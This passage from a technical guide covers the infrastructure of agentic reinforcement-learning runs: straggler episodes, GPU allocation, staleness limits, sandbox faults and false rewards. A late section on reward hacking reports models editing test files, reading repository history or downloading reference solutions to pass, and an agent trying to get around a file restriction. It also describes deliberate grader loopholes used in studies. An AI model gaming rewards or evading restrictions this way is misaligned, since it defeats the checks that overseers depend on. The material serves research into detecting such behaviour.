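Letting the straggler skip the queue would save 3 minutes, and giving it its own GPU would save another 7.5. With both changes, it would still take 19.5 minutes, nearly twice as long as the ordinary episode, because it involves generating more text and running more commands.

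### What four stragglers cost

Suppose that 60 of the 64 episodes in the running example finish within 10 minutes and the other four run until a 30-minute limit stops them. The run uses eight GPUs, first to generate the episodes and then to train on them. Each GPU holds a copy of the model and serves eight episodes, and the four slow episodes are on four different GPUs.

From minute 10 to minute 30, four GPUs have nothing to do. The other four are underfilled, because each has room for eight episodes and serves one. With the slowdown of 1.5 from the table, a full GPU produces 8/1.5, or 5.3, times as much text as a GPU with one episode. An underfilled GPU therefore does about a fifth of the work it could. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, those 20 minutes cost:

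| | GPU-minutes per step | Cost per step | Cost of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four idle GPUs | 80 | $4.00 | $400 |
| Unused capacity of four underfilled GPUs | 65 | $3.25 | $325 |
| Useful work on the stragglers | 15 | $0.75 | $75 |

Of the rollout's 240 GPU-minutes, 60% go unused, and the extra 20 minutes per step add 33 hours to the run. If the trainer had its own GPUs, they would also be idle for the whole rollout.

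An underfilled GPU needs more episodes to use its full capacity, while an idle one is free for another job. Moving all four stragglers onto one GPU would free three more GPUs, but the rollout wouldn't end any sooner. Underfilled GPUs are easy to miss because the standard utilization figure counts a GPU as busy whenever any program is running on it. The number of active episodes per GPU is a better measure.

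### How slow the slowest episodes are

Published runs have had worse stragglers than this. In the coding rollouts that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues profiled, the slowest episode took more than four times as long as the median. *Libra* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest 10% of episodes on a set of coding tasks took up over half of the rollout time. Gao and colleagues describe a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs in which the episode with the most turns had over 40 times the average, and the longest step took 1.5 hours.

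Chen, Tan and colleagues attribute long episodes mainly to what the tools return. In one of their examples, the model made 8 tool calls without a failure and used about 7,400 tokens. In two others, where some calls failed, the model made 46 and 50 calls and reached the limit of about 41,000 tokens. But hard tasks probably cause both failed commands and long episodes, so these examples don't show how much time a team would save by preventing the failures.

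The most detailed figures on trainer waits come from four runs that Chen and colleagues carried out for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware. All four were asynchronous, and in all four the trainer waited for the generator:

| Model | Trainer and generator GPUs | Trainer's wait | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 64 and 192 | 30% | Long reasoning, and tasks slightly too hard for the model |
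| GLM-5 | 128 and 128 | 74% | Too many easy tasks, and tool calls per episode rose from 20 to 51 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 32–48 and 24 | 30–60% | Episodes grew longer, and sandbox problems limited how many could run at once |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with pausing | 32 and 64 | 60% | About 12,000 tokens of text per turn |

In the third run, one slow episode took about 7,500 seconds, just over two hours. Between 3 and 8% of that run's episodes reached the 128,000-token limit. The team had also tried to run 960 episodes at once, but some sandboxes failed and others took an hour to start, so it went back to 96 and later used up to 360. A resource limit on the team's account with the sandbox provider had caused the failures and delays.

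### Matching the generator and the trainer

Chen and colleagues treat the run as a queue, which the generator fills with episodes and the trainer empties. If E episodes are in progress, each takes an average of L minutes and the trainer accepts a share a of them, the generator delivers

g = a · E / L

episodes per minute. The trainer can process c episodes per minute, which is the batch size divided by the time it spends computing an update. If g is smaller than c, the trainer waits for about 1 − g/c of the time. If g is larger, finished episodes pile up and become stale.

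In the first run, the generator delivered 1.95 episodes per second and the trainer could process 2.75, so the trainer should have spent 29% of its time waiting. The measured share was 30%. In the GLM-5 run, the trainer was about five times as fast as the generator, so it should have spent about 80% of its time waiting, and the measured share was 74%.

The queue filled quickly, but that wait was still long because the trainer discarded more than half of the groups. Every attempt in those groups had passed. Harder tasks would have produced more usable episodes without extra GPUs.

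The right division of GPUs also changes during a run. In a test by Chen, Tan and colleagues, raising the output length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens made the rollout take 95 times as long, but the weight update only 3.9 times as long. In one of their training runs, the average length grew from about 2,500 tokens to 11,500, and the rollout gradually became slower than the update.

The Libra system moves GPUs between episode generation and training while the run continues. It also spreads the model over more GPUs for long episodes than for short ones. Its reported throughput is up to 4.2 times that of other systems, on clusters of 48 and 160 processors. A team with eight GPUs has far fewer to move, and can instead check every 20 steps or so how long the trainer is waiting for episodes, then restart with a different division of GPUs if necessary.

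### Limits on tokens, turns and time

The simplest way to handle a straggler is to stop it at a time limit. In the running example, a 15-minute limit would halve the rollout time and save $6 per step, but it would also cut off every episode that would have succeeded between minute 15 and minute 30.

A limit on tokens or turns stops an episode at the same point however busy the machines are. A time limit can cut off an episode on an overloaded server even though it would have finished on a less busy one. But a token limit cannot stop a command that hangs, so it makes sense to use a token limit for ordinary long episodes, a short time limit for each command, and a generous time limit for the whole episode.

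The profile can show where to set the limits. If episodes that run past 15 minutes almost never succeed, the team can stop them there with little loss. The team should repeat this check as the model improves, because it may learn to solve tasks that take longer.

### Letting each episode run at its own pace

Some training software handles all episodes in rounds. In each round, it generates one action for every episode, runs all the commands, and waits for the slowest one to finish before starting the next round. Suppose one episode's commands take 1 second and then 9, and another's take 9 seconds and then 1. In rounds, the commands take 9 + 9 = 18 seconds. If each episode continues as soon as its own command finishes, both episodes finish their commands in 10 seconds.

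Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, their report on a training system called ROLL Flash, measured this change and several others. They used two sets of tasks, one of software repairs and one of household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld:

| Training set-up | Software tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, in rounds | 10.22 h | 13.37 h |
| Synchronous, independent episodes | 8.32 h | 8.44 h |
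| The same, with spare episodes | 7.66 h | 7.85 h |
| Asynchronous, independent episodes | 6.09 h | 5.87 h |
| The same, with spare episodes | 5.65 h | 4.91 h |

Independent episodes alone cut training time by 19% on the software tasks and 37% on ALFWorld. The gain depends on how much command times vary. In simulations with an average delay of 10 seconds, the gain was small when the delays were nearly equal, but step time fell from 892 to 362 seconds when the standard deviation was 10 seconds.

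This change doesn't reduce training quality, because the same version of the model still produces every episode in the batch. A team should make it before the others. Stragglers still cause delays, though, because the rollout doesn't end until the slowest episode finishes.

### Launching spare episodes

A run can start more episodes than it needs and stop the rest once it has enough. For the spare-episode rows in the table, Lu and colleagues started 17 attempts at each of 9 tasks instead of 16 at each of 8. Starting these extra episodes, 20% more in total, cut training time by a further 7 to 16%.

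The gain depends on whether the spares are new tasks or more attempts at the same ones. Gao and colleagues tested both on mathematics problems with tools, starting from 32 tasks with 8 attempts each:

| Tasks × attempts | Extra episodes | Rollout speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 8 | none | 1.00× |
| 36 × 8 | 12.5% | 1.30× |
| 32 × 12 | 50% | 1.24× |
| 36 × 12 | 69% | 1.62× |

Four extra tasks helped more than four extra attempts at every task, and needed a quarter as many additional episodes. One likely reason is that some tasks are slow on every attempt, and only extra tasks let the run skip them altogether.

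GRPO's groups also make spare attempts less useful. In the running example, one episode in 16 is a straggler. If stragglers occur independently and the run starts 72 episodes, there is a 96% chance that at least 64 finish within 10 minutes. But the trainer needs eight finished attempts at each of eight tasks. With nine attempts per task, the chance that every group is complete within 10 minutes is only 41%. Ten attempts per task raise the chance to 84%, but the run then has to start 25% more episodes than the 64 it needs.

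The SemiAnalysis run with the 30% trainer wait used far more spares and discarded 60% of the episodes it started. At that rate, the running example would start 160 episodes to use 64. At Amazon's prices, the extra sandboxes would cost little compared with the GPU time spent generating text that is never used for training. Chen and colleagues already had three times as many generator GPUs as trainer GPUs. Spare episodes work best when the GPUs would otherwise have unused capacity.

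### Scheduling episodes by their expected length

When there are more episodes than the GPUs can serve at once, the order in which they start affects how long the rollout takes. Suppose a GPU can run two episodes at a time and has four to run, which need 10, 10, 10 and 30 minutes. If the long one starts last, the rollout takes 40 minutes. If it starts first, the three short ones run one after another alongside it, and the rollout takes 30 minutes.

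It is hard to know in advance which episodes will be long, so Heddle uses a small language model to estimate each episode's remaining length after every turn. It gives the longest episodes priority, runs them on less crowded GPUs and splits the model being trained across more GPUs for them. On 64 GPUs, Zhang and colleagues measured Heddle's rollout throughput at 1.1 to 2.5 times that of slime and verl, two widely used training frameworks. Prioritizing long episodes, without the other changes, made rollouts 1.1 to 1.26 times as fast.

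*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) uses one attempt at each task to predict the length of the other attempts in its group. It also divides long responses into pieces that can move between GPUs. On 256 GPUs, throughput rose by 44 to 104%, and the time spent on the slowest responses fell by 72 to 94%. These were reasoning tasks, in which the model writes one long response and runs no commands.

The method may work less well for agents, because it relies on attempts at the same task having similar lengths. Zhang and colleagues found that these lengths often diverge, for example when one attempt fails a test and needs several more turns to fix the problem. But *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of turns is similar within a group on its agent tasks. A planner can check this in the profile by comparing the spread of lengths within groups with the spread between them.

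WAR also favours short episodes, whereas Heddle starts long ones first. When short episodes finish, they free GPU memory for the stored text of the long ones. Both policies improved on the standard schedulers, probably because they address different shortages. Heddle's order helps when long episodes lose time in the queue, while WAR's helps when memory is full and the GPUs have to process earlier turns again.

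An agent can also lose its sandbox while waiting in a queue. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, the platform deletes a sandbox that has received no command for a certain time, which ends the episode. Their scheduler therefore moves an episode to the front of the queue when its sandbox is close to expiring.

On 16 H100 GPUs, WAR raised throughput by up to 1.6 times under heavy load. Under light load, when the order of the episodes matters less, WAR predicts several tokens ahead by matching earlier episodes, and the model checks these predictions together. This raised throughput by 1.4 times without changing the probability distribution of the model's outputs.

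The running example would gain little from reordering, because its eight GPUs can serve all 64 episodes at once. Heddle required about 15,000 lines of code and WAR about 7,000, so a small lab should use such a scheduler only if its framework already includes one.

### Pausing and resuming slow episodes

A run can also pause unfinished episodes, update the weights and finish those episodes in a later step. This technique, called partial rollout, keeps the work already done, whereas using time limits or spare episodes means discarding it.

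In the fourth SemiAnalysis run, slime paused unfinished episodes whenever a batch was full or new weights arrived. For mathematics problems, the software only needs to save the text. A coding episode also needs its sandbox, with the half-edited files inside, and this created extra work:

- The software had to record which sandbox belonged to which episode and keep it running between steps.
- If a sandbox failed during the pause, the team could not restore it and marked the episode as failed.
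- slime deleted the stored results of earlier turns, so the GPUs had to process the whole text again when the episode resumed.

The memory cost is modest at a small scale. Four paused episodes in the running example would reserve 32 GiB.

Training quality is a harder problem, because the model that resumes the episode has different weights from the one that started it. It finds edits and files in the sandbox that it might never have made. If the attempt then fails, the update also discourages the new model's actions, even if the earlier edits caused the failure. Chen and colleagues suspect this contributed to the run's low success rate. They had no comparison run without pausing, so the tasks may instead have been too hard.

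The same mismatch occurs whenever the generator receives new weights mid-episode, even without a pause. To avoid it completely, a run has to finish each episode with the weights it began with or restart the episode in a fresh sandbox.

### Asynchronous training with a staleness limit

Asynchronous training removes most of the wait by updating the weights while slow episodes continue. The staleness limit s is the maximum number of weight updates allowed between the start of an episode and its use in training. With s = 1, a trainer at version 10 of the weights can use episodes that started with version 9 or 10.

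Lu and colleagues derive a bound that shows why small limits already help. If a generator can run K episodes at once and each batch has N, the generation time per batch is at most

(N / K) · (average episode time) + (longest episode time) / (s + 1)

The longest episode's contribution falls by half at a limit of 1 and by two thirds at a limit of 2, so each further increase in the limit gains less. In a test on mathematics problems with 24 trainer and 16 generator GPUs, a limit of 1 raised throughput by 28% over synchronous training, and a limit of 2 raised it by 64%. Limits above 2 brought no further gain.

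With independent episodes, asynchronous training took 27 to 30% less time than synchronous training on the agentic tasks in the table above. In a separate comparison, Gao and colleagues similarly found that overlapping the rollout and the update raised throughput by 31 to 47%.

Using this method in the running example would require dividing the eight GPUs between updating the model and running episodes. If the update takes 3 minutes on all eight GPUs, it would take about 12 minutes on two. The average episode lasts at most 11.25 minutes, so the other six GPUs could complete about 64 episodes in a similar time by starting a new one whenever one finishes. A step would take around 12 minutes instead of 33, and at $3 per GPU-hour the 100 steps would cost $480 instead of $1,320. This estimate assumes that the work divides perfectly and that the model and its training data fit on two GPUs.

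A 30-minute episode would then last through two or three weight updates. With a staleness limit of 1, the trainer would have to wait for it or discard it. RollArt discards such episodes, so the staleness limit also acts as a time limit of at most two steps. Faster steps shorten this time limit.

Asynchrony therefore does not remove stragglers, as Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also point out. In RollArt's production run, with a limit of 1, the trainer still waited for up to 62% of a step.

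#### Groups that wait for their slowest member

GRPO adds another delay because the trainer cannot calculate a group's advantages until every episode in it has finished. If the four stragglers in the running example belong to four different tasks, half of the groups are incomplete, and their 28 finished episodes become staler while they wait.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this by making one attempt per task and sending it to the trainer immediately. Without a group average, they need a second model like the one proximal policy optimization uses, which takes extra memory. They update it twice for every update of the main model.

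They also ignore any token whose probability has changed too much since the generator wrote it. For coding tasks, they keep a token only if the current model's probability for it is between 0.2 and 4 times its original probability.

The method raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same token rule raised it to 27.0%. The 2.8-point difference is only 14 tasks, so chance may explain part of it. The token rule seems to matter more, because standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps while GRPO with the rule remained stable. A 100-step run might end before such a collapse, but a team planning to extend its run should watch for one.

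### How much staleness a run can tolerate

Qin and colleagues prefer synchronous training because every episode comes from the current model, as the algorithm assumes. This makes results easier to reproduce and faults easier to trace. Xu and colleagues make the same case. The evidence on how much staleness harms training is mixed:

| Run | Staleness limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, mathematics | 2 and 8 | About the same final scores as synchronous training |
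| Gao and colleagues, mixed agentic tasks | 2, compared with 1 | Faster progress at first, but slightly later to reach the target score |
| NVIDIA, software tasks | 4 | Too much, according to preliminary experiments |
| Chen and colleagues, software tasks | 16 | Rewards flat in one run and slow to recover in another |

The mathematics result is the most reassuring, but it involves no sandboxes. NVIDIA's warning is about the right kind of task, but it dates from February 2026 and includes no measurements. The tasks in the SemiAnalysis runs were too easy or too hard, so we can learn little about staleness from them. The staleness limits are also hard to compare, because how much a model changes in one update depends on the learning rate and the batch.

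For agentic tasks, a limit of 1 is the safest starting point. Gao and colleagues found that larger limits, up to 6, made steps at most 1.22 times as fast, so a larger limit adds risk for little gain in speed.

A small lab can first try synchronous training with independent episodes and sensible limits. If the running example stopped every episode at 10 minutes, a step would take about 13 minutes, nearly as fast as the asynchronous estimate. Asynchronous training would then help mainly by keeping the slow episodes, and only if the staleness limit doesn't discard them. A lab that doesn't need the slow episodes can stay synchronous. If it does need them, it has to accept a higher staleness limit, pausing or longer steps.

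### Whether dropping slow episodes favours short tasks

Time limits, spare episodes and strict staleness limits all remove long episodes more often than short ones. If some tasks always take longer, the model trains on them less, even though the list of tasks stays the same. Spare tasks have the strongest effect, because the run can leave out the same slow task every time it comes up.

Within a group, the effect depends on how the trainer treats the missing attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task succeed, but two of the successes are slow. If all eight finish, each success has an advantage of +1. If the trainer drops the two slow successes, they have no effect on the model. If it gives them a reward of 0 because they ran out of time, each slow success has an advantage of −0.58, and the update makes a correct but slow approach less likely. This can be reasonable if the team wants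 quick solutions, but otherwise the trainer should leave these attempts out.

Asynchronous training has a milder form of the problem. Qin and colleagues note that short responses fill the early batches because they finish first. The mix of lengths evens out later, as long as the trainer eventually accepts the long responses.

None of these studies measured how much the bias changes what an agent learns. The effect may be small where long episodes are mostly failures. Chen, Tan and colleagues found that failed episodes in their coding tasks were concentrated among the longest. Dropping these long failures would still remove examples of unproductive loops that the model should learn to avoid.

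A team can test for the bias by letting every episode run to the end in one training step out of ten, then comparing the success rate and mix of tasks with those in the ordinary batches. If the slow episodes succeed about as often as the others, the run is discarding useful data.

### GPUs reserved for a judge model

Some tasks need a language model to judge the result, and a team may set aside GPUs for it. These GPUs are often idle because the judge has work only when an episode ends. In a test by Gao and colleagues, four of 32 GPUs ran a judge with 7 billion parameters, and those four averaged 7.4% utilization. At $3 per GPU-hour, their unused capacity costs about $11 an hour.

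Gao and colleagues moved the judge to a serverless platform, which runs it on shared GPUs only when a request arrives. In a test with three training jobs on 16 GPUs, this freed the four judge GPUs for generation, doubling the number of generation GPUs from four to eight. Rollout time fell from 158 seconds to 77, and utilization of the judge's GPUs rose from 6% to 88%. The speedup came from the extra generation GPUs, and the bill for the shared GPUs still has to be added. Sending a request to the platform took 0.01 seconds on average and at most 2.1 seconds.

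A small team can get the same benefit by paying per request for a hosted judge, if the judge responds quickly enough. The team can also run the judge on the generator's GPUs, where it takes up memory that the episodes could use but can run on the capacity that stragglers leave idle. The running example needs no judge because its tests compute the reward.

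## Keeping infrastructure failures out of the reward

Slow sandboxes waste time, and broken ones can also teach the model the wrong thing. In a coding run, tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as a crashed container. If the training software doesn't record why an episode failed, GRPO treats the crash as a wrong answer.

### How a fault becomes a false reward

Suppose the model repairs a bug, but its container crashes before the training software can extract the patch. The grader then runs the tests on the unrepaired code, they fail, and the episode gets a reward of 0. A correct patch also gets 0 if network rules block a download that a test needs, or if the grader stops the tests too soon. Yan and colleagues found a grading set-up that specified no time limit, so their software used its default of 300 seconds. Some reference solutions, the correct patches supplied with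 the tasks, failed under this limit but passed with 1,800 seconds.

Other faults damage the patch itself. Some task images already contain edits to the code, which can end up in the extracted patch and may prevent it from applying to a fresh copy of the image. In a 20-step test run at Amazon, the grader had to undo such edits in 165 of 640 gradings. Without that step, all 165 would have scored 0, although 72 of the 168 attempts at the affected tasks succeeded. An early version of the team's editing tool read only the first 2,000 lines of a file, so saving an edit could delete the rest. When the team reproduced this fault, 408 edits deleted 655,315 lines.

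Faults can also produce false successes. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In about 2.5% of the tasks the team inspected, the grader itself applied the reference solution, so an attempt could pass regardless of what the model did.

### One false zero in a group of eight

A false reward affects every advantage in the group, because each is calculated from the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task are correct, but one of the four gets a reward of 0 because its container crashed. The mean reward falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.48.

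| Episodes | True rewards | One false zero | Crashed episode left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but the container crashed (1) | +1.00 | −0.77 | – |
| Correct (3) | +1.00 | +1.29 | +1.15 |
| Wrong (4) | −1.00 | −0.77 | −0.87 |

If an infrastructure crash gives an episode a false reward of zero, the update discourages the episode's correct actions as strongly as it discourages those in a wrong attempt. The false zero also gives the other successful episodes too much credit and the failed ones too small a penalty. Leaving the crashed episode out removes the harmful update and brings the other episodes' advantages closer to their true values.

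The damage is worse on very easy and very hard tasks. If all eight attempts are correct, every advantage should be zero, but if one crashes and is wrongly scored zero, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. If only one attempt is correct and its container crashes, its advantage falls from +2.65 to zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### How often faults occur

Gao and colleagues saw environment failures in about one in ten steps in production. At that rate, the running example would have about ten affected steps. We can't tell from this how many rewards would be false, because an affected step may lose one episode or dozens.

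Du and colleagues excluded 2.4% of episodes with the OpenHands harness, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code because of timeouts or failed set-up. In the running example, that would be about 150 to 450 of the 6,400 episodes. If the failures were independent, between 18% and 45% of groups of eight would contain at least one failed episode. Some of the timeouts were probably slow attempts rather than faults, especially with Claude Code, where most exclusions were timeouts.

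To measure how test conditions alone can change a reward, Yan and colleagues graded the reference solutions to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under 16 combinations of eight settings, including processor limits, memory, network access and time zone. Fifteen solutions passed under some combinations and failed under others. Eleven of them, already mentioned, depend on outbound traffic, and the other four depend on processor settings. In SWE-Gym, the same problem affected 115 of 2,401 tasks, or 4.8%. Amazon's production campaigns didn't use any of the 15 tasks, so these figures count vulnerable tasks rather than false rewards.

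Launch failures depend heavily on scale. When Chen and colleagues ran 960 episodes simultaneously, sandboxes died or took an hour to start. They could not find the cause during training and suspected that they were misusing the interface of Modal, their sandbox provider. They and Modal later traced the problem to the account's resource limit, and a high number of sandboxes ran stably once Modal raised it. A team can check for such limits before renting GPUs by starting the planned number of sandboxes and running one command in each.

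### Checking tasks before training

The protection that takes the fewest resources is to grade two patches for every task before the run begins. The reference solution should pass, and an empty patch, which changes nothing, should fail. Yan and colleagues require each result to occur twice, in new sandboxes with the same settings as the training run.

Checking a task this way takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours. An Amazon machine that holds 21 standard sandboxes costs $4.75 an hour, or about $0.23 per sandbox-hour. The running example would need 800 tasks if it never repeated one, and checking them all would cost about $11 to $25.

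At Amazon, the check rejected two tasks from the Django web framework because an empty patch passed their tests. It also rejected a task whose reference solution failed without network access. Such a check would catch most graders that apply the reference solution themselves, since an empty patch would pass their tests.

The check can miss tests that fail by chance. A test that fails a third of the time, like one Tencent's engineers found, still has a 44% chance of passing twice. The check also uses stored patches, so it can't reveal faults in the editing tool or patch extraction. To test those steps, a team can have a script make the known fix inside an ordinary episode sandbox and then run the normal extraction and grading.

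The settings can still change after the check, so Amazon's current grader compares each sandbox's settings, including network access and processor, memory and time limits, with the declared values before it runs the tests. In one set of 7,514 stored readings, the sandbox's memory differed from the declared amount in 116.

### Grading in a clean sandbox

A clean grading sandbox protects the reward from leftover changes as well as deliberate tampering. Yan and colleagues ran 787 gradings per method, some in sandboxes where they had planted leftover changes. Resetting only the code repository between gradings produced 64 wrong results, while Sandman's fuller check of the sandbox's state produced none. Reusing sandboxes is also risky because a single defective one can corrupt several rewards. At Amazon, one defective sandbox was followed by four false zeros.

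In Amazon's traces, waiting for new grading sandboxes usually took a few percent of step time. Du and colleagues also put everything the grader needs into the task image, so that grading doesn't depend on an outside server. This raised median grading time from 2.7 to 3.8 seconds, a small increase in exchange for more reproducible rewards.

### Recording the cause and retrying

The training software needs at least three outcomes for an episode: passed, failed and no valid result. It should also record the cause of every missing result. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean open-weight model, logs a reason for every unsuccessful episode. A simple set of rules might look like this:

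| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The tests ran and failed | Give a reward of 0 |
| The model reached its turn or token limit | Grade the patch it has produced |
| The sandbox never started | Start the episode again |
| The sandbox crashed during the episode | Find the cause, then restart or exclude the episode |
| Grading ended without a result | Grade the same patch in a new sandbox |

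Crashes during an episode are the hardest to classify, because the model may have caused them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that creates a million files and exhausts the sandbox's memory. If the trainer excludes every such episode, the model never learns to avoid the behaviour. When several unrelated tasks crash on one machine, the cause is probably an infrastructure fault. The model probably caused the crash if it follows the same command in several attempts.

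Retrying is safe when a sandbox has not started or when the patch is already saved. Retrying a single command that timed out is risky because the command may have done part of its work, so Sandman sends each command only once.

Retries also work poorly during an outage, as the estimates from three of Amazon's production campaigns show:

| Campaign | Failed attempts to start | Retries that also failed | Requests that failed despite a retry |
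|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 9% | 0.02% |
| B | 3.0% | 13% | 0.35% |
| C | 8.8% | 54% | up to 3.3% |

In campaign C, nearly all the failures came from an unreachable cluster service that has to approve each new sandbox. More than half of the retries hit the same problem. It makes sense to wait longer before each successive retry, and to pause launching new episodes if many fail at once.

### Repairing or discarding damaged groups

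When retries don't help, the trainer has to leave the episode out of both the weight update and the group's mean and standard deviation. If it only gave the episode zero weight in the update, the other episodes' advantages would still be wrong, as in the middle column of the group example. Du and colleagues exclude failed episodes from both calculations.

Some training software expects a fixed group size. If more than half of a group's episodes are valid (at least five in a group of eight), Upstage copies valid episodes until the group is full again. Otherwise, it discards the group. Copying uses no extra sandbox time, but a copied episode has twice the influence on the update and adds no new information. Sandman's trainer can instead run a new attempt, which provides new data but requires another full episode and makes the rest of the group wait.

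If failures were independent and occurred at a rate of 7.1%, the highest Du and colleagues report, Upstage's rule would discard only about one group in 700. Outages could lead it to discard more because they can remove most of a group at once.

### A time limit for each stage

A single time limit for the whole episode has to allow for the slowest normal attempt, so it detects a stuck sandbox very late. Du and colleagues use a separate limit for each stage, based on times like these from 3,699 episodes with OpenHands:

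| Stage | Median | 99th percentile | Share of average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the sandbox | 7.7 s | 275 s | 2.3% |
| Starting the harness | 4.0 s | 8.4 s | 0.5% |
| The model's work | 708 s | 2,801 s | 91.3% |
| Grading | 4.1 s | 929 s | 3.9% |
| Whole episode | 770 s | 3,189 s | 100% |

With a single time limit of 3,200 seconds, a sandbox that never starts would occupy its slot for 53 minutes. A separate five-minute limit on creation would free the slot much sooner and would rarely interrupt a healthy start. It would also make clear that the infrastructure caused the failure, since the model hasn't done anything yet.

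A timeout during grading is ambiguous because it may come from an infrastructure failure or an endless loop in the patch. The trainer can grade the patch again in a new sandbox. If the patch times out twice while the reference solution finishes normally, a reward of 0 is reasonable.

### Sandboxes that outlive their request

Time limits and retries can also create sandboxes that no episode is waiting for. Suppose the training software requests a sandbox, times out after five minutes and sends a second request. If the cluster had already accepted the first request, that sandbox may still start.

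In a stress test at Amazon, 5,904 of 13,516 sandboxes remained until the job ended. The agents could not have been using at least 4,181 of them. Yan and colleagues put the GPU time lost at no more than 974 to 1,347 hours, depending on how they count it. At the list price they use elsewhere, that is about $20,000 to $27,000.

Leftover sandboxes also use up the quota on a hosted service, which caused some of the late failures in the runs by Chen and colleagues. The running example creates 128 sandboxes per step. If one in ten were left over, a quota of 1,000 would run out after about 68 steps. The launch errors would then look like a sudden fault in the service, although the leak had begun in the first step.

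The component that requests a sandbox should stay responsible for deleting it, even after the episode has given up. Sandman handles three cases:

- If the caller cancels during creation, Sandman waits for the sandbox to appear, then deletes it or keeps it for a later episode.
- If the cluster reports an error but has created the sandbox anyway, Sandman looks it up by name and deletes it only if a unique identifier matches. A simpler version without this check deleted another owner's sandbox in all 40 trials.
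- If a deletion fails or the reply gets lost, Sandman repeats the request until the cluster confirms it.

As a fallback, Kubernetes deletes any remaining sandboxes once the trainer's container is gone, but this frees nothing while the run continues. Sandman does not regularly search for ownerless sandboxes. A small team can add this check by labelling each sandbox with its run and episode, then regularly deleting those whose episode has ended. On a hosted service, setting a maximum sandbox lifetime somewhat longer than the longest permitted episode gives further protection.

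Not all sandbox software cleans up after a cancelled request. In tests with 300 requests per system, Sandman and agent-sandbox left no sandboxes behind, while OpenSandbox left 191 after 215 cancellations. OpenSandbox would have deleted them after four hours, the lifetime the team had set.

### A grading change and a lower pass rate

Better checks don't guarantee a better model. Yan and colleagues compared their original grading method with a new one in six pairs of 150-step training runs, and fixed the design and analysis before the first run. The new method combined the check of tasks before training, a pool of reusable grading sandboxes, and password-like tokens that control access to the sandboxes.

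After training, each model made eight attempts at each of 112 held-out tasks. The average pass rate was 46.1% with the new method and 48.4% with the original, a difference of 2.33 percentage points. The new method did worse in five pairs and tied in one.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −4.22 to −0.43 points, which excludes zero. A second test, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, gave a p-value of 0.0625. That is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is also the lowest value this test can give with five non-zero differences. The result is a reason for concern about the new method, but six pairs are too few to rule out chance.

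The experiment also can't show which change was responsible. The check had removed three of the 89 training tasks, which supplied 2.5% of the graded episodes in the original runs, so the two groups of models trained on different data. The new method also used the undersized pool that had delayed half of the gradings. Those delays could have changed which episodes reached the trainer first and how stale they were. Testing each change separately against the original would have taken 24 runs instead of 12, and would still have missed effects that appear only when the changes occur together.

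### Studies of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by altering the tests. Studying it depends on distinguishing real solutions from false successes, so a faulty grader can produce the effect the study is meant to measure.

Suppose a blocked download makes a task's tests impossible to pass honestly. Seven of eight attempts are honest and get a reward of 0, while one bypasses the tests and gets 1. GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +2.65, so the broken task trains the model to cheat. Researchers might conclude that the model prefers cheating, although it had no other way to earn a reward.

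Faults can also hide reward hacking. An agent that tampers with its sandbox may crash it, as happened at DeepSeek when an agent tried to get around a file restriction. Filtering out every crash would remove such episodes from the study. If the grader passes every attempt at a task, all the advantages are zero, so training can't reinforce a shortcut on that task.

The rates of cheating and of grader faults can be similar. Du and colleagues report these figures from before they added defences:

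| Behaviour or fault | Rate |
|---|---|
| The model reads the repository's history, which may contain the fix | 4.6–20.5% |
| The model edits test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| The model downloads the reference solution | 1.9% |
| The grader applies the reference solution | 2.5% |

Even the first three rows need checking, because programmers often have good reasons to read a project's history or update its tests. Yan and colleagues searched 211,625 episodes for patches that changed test configuration files. They found ten that had received a reward, and the edit had not changed the result in any of them.

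Infrastructure faults can also make two models score differently. In one evaluation, Du and colleagues counted episodes lost to harness failures as 0, and four runs of the same starting model differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. When they counted only tasks that had run, the gap shrank to 0.8 points. A study that expects an effect of a few points should therefore report how many episodes each model lost and compare scores with and without them.

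In some studies, researchers leave a loophole in the grader on purpose. They can add a patch that exploits it to the check they run before training, alongside the reference solution and the empty patch. The exploit patch should pass only in the runs with the loophole, while the reference solution should pass and the empty patch should fail in both those runs and the control runs. After training, the team can regrade every rewarded patch with the loophole closed and read the transcripts of those that now fail.

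## Choosing the software that coordinates the run

Retries, time limits and clean grading sandboxes only help if a program applies them to every episode. That program is usually the training framework, which also controls when each GPU is busy or idle. Many frameworks are free, so the main cost of choosing one is paying staff to get it working with a particular model, harness and sandbox.

### What a framework connects

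A framework keeps a queue of tasks and controls how many episodes run at once. For each episode, it starts a sandbox and a harness, connects the harness to an inference server, and sends the result for grading. It groups finished episodes for the trainer, then sends the new weights to the inference servers. It also records which version of the weights each episode used.

Prime Intellect's framework prime-rl divides this work among an inference server, a trainer and an orchestrator, according to the company's *Overview*. The orchestrator, which needs no GPU, runs the episodes, calculates the advantages, assembles the batches and passes on new weights. Chen and colleagues liked this design because it makes clear which program is in charge.

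### Recording the exact tokens

An existing agent program such as Claude Code exchanges text with the model, but the trainer needs tokens, and the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. Suppose the model wrote "testing" as two tokens, "test" with probability 0.6, then "ing" with probability 0.9. If the software saves only the text and converts it back later, it may get the single token "testing", which the model would have chosen with probability, say, 0.01.

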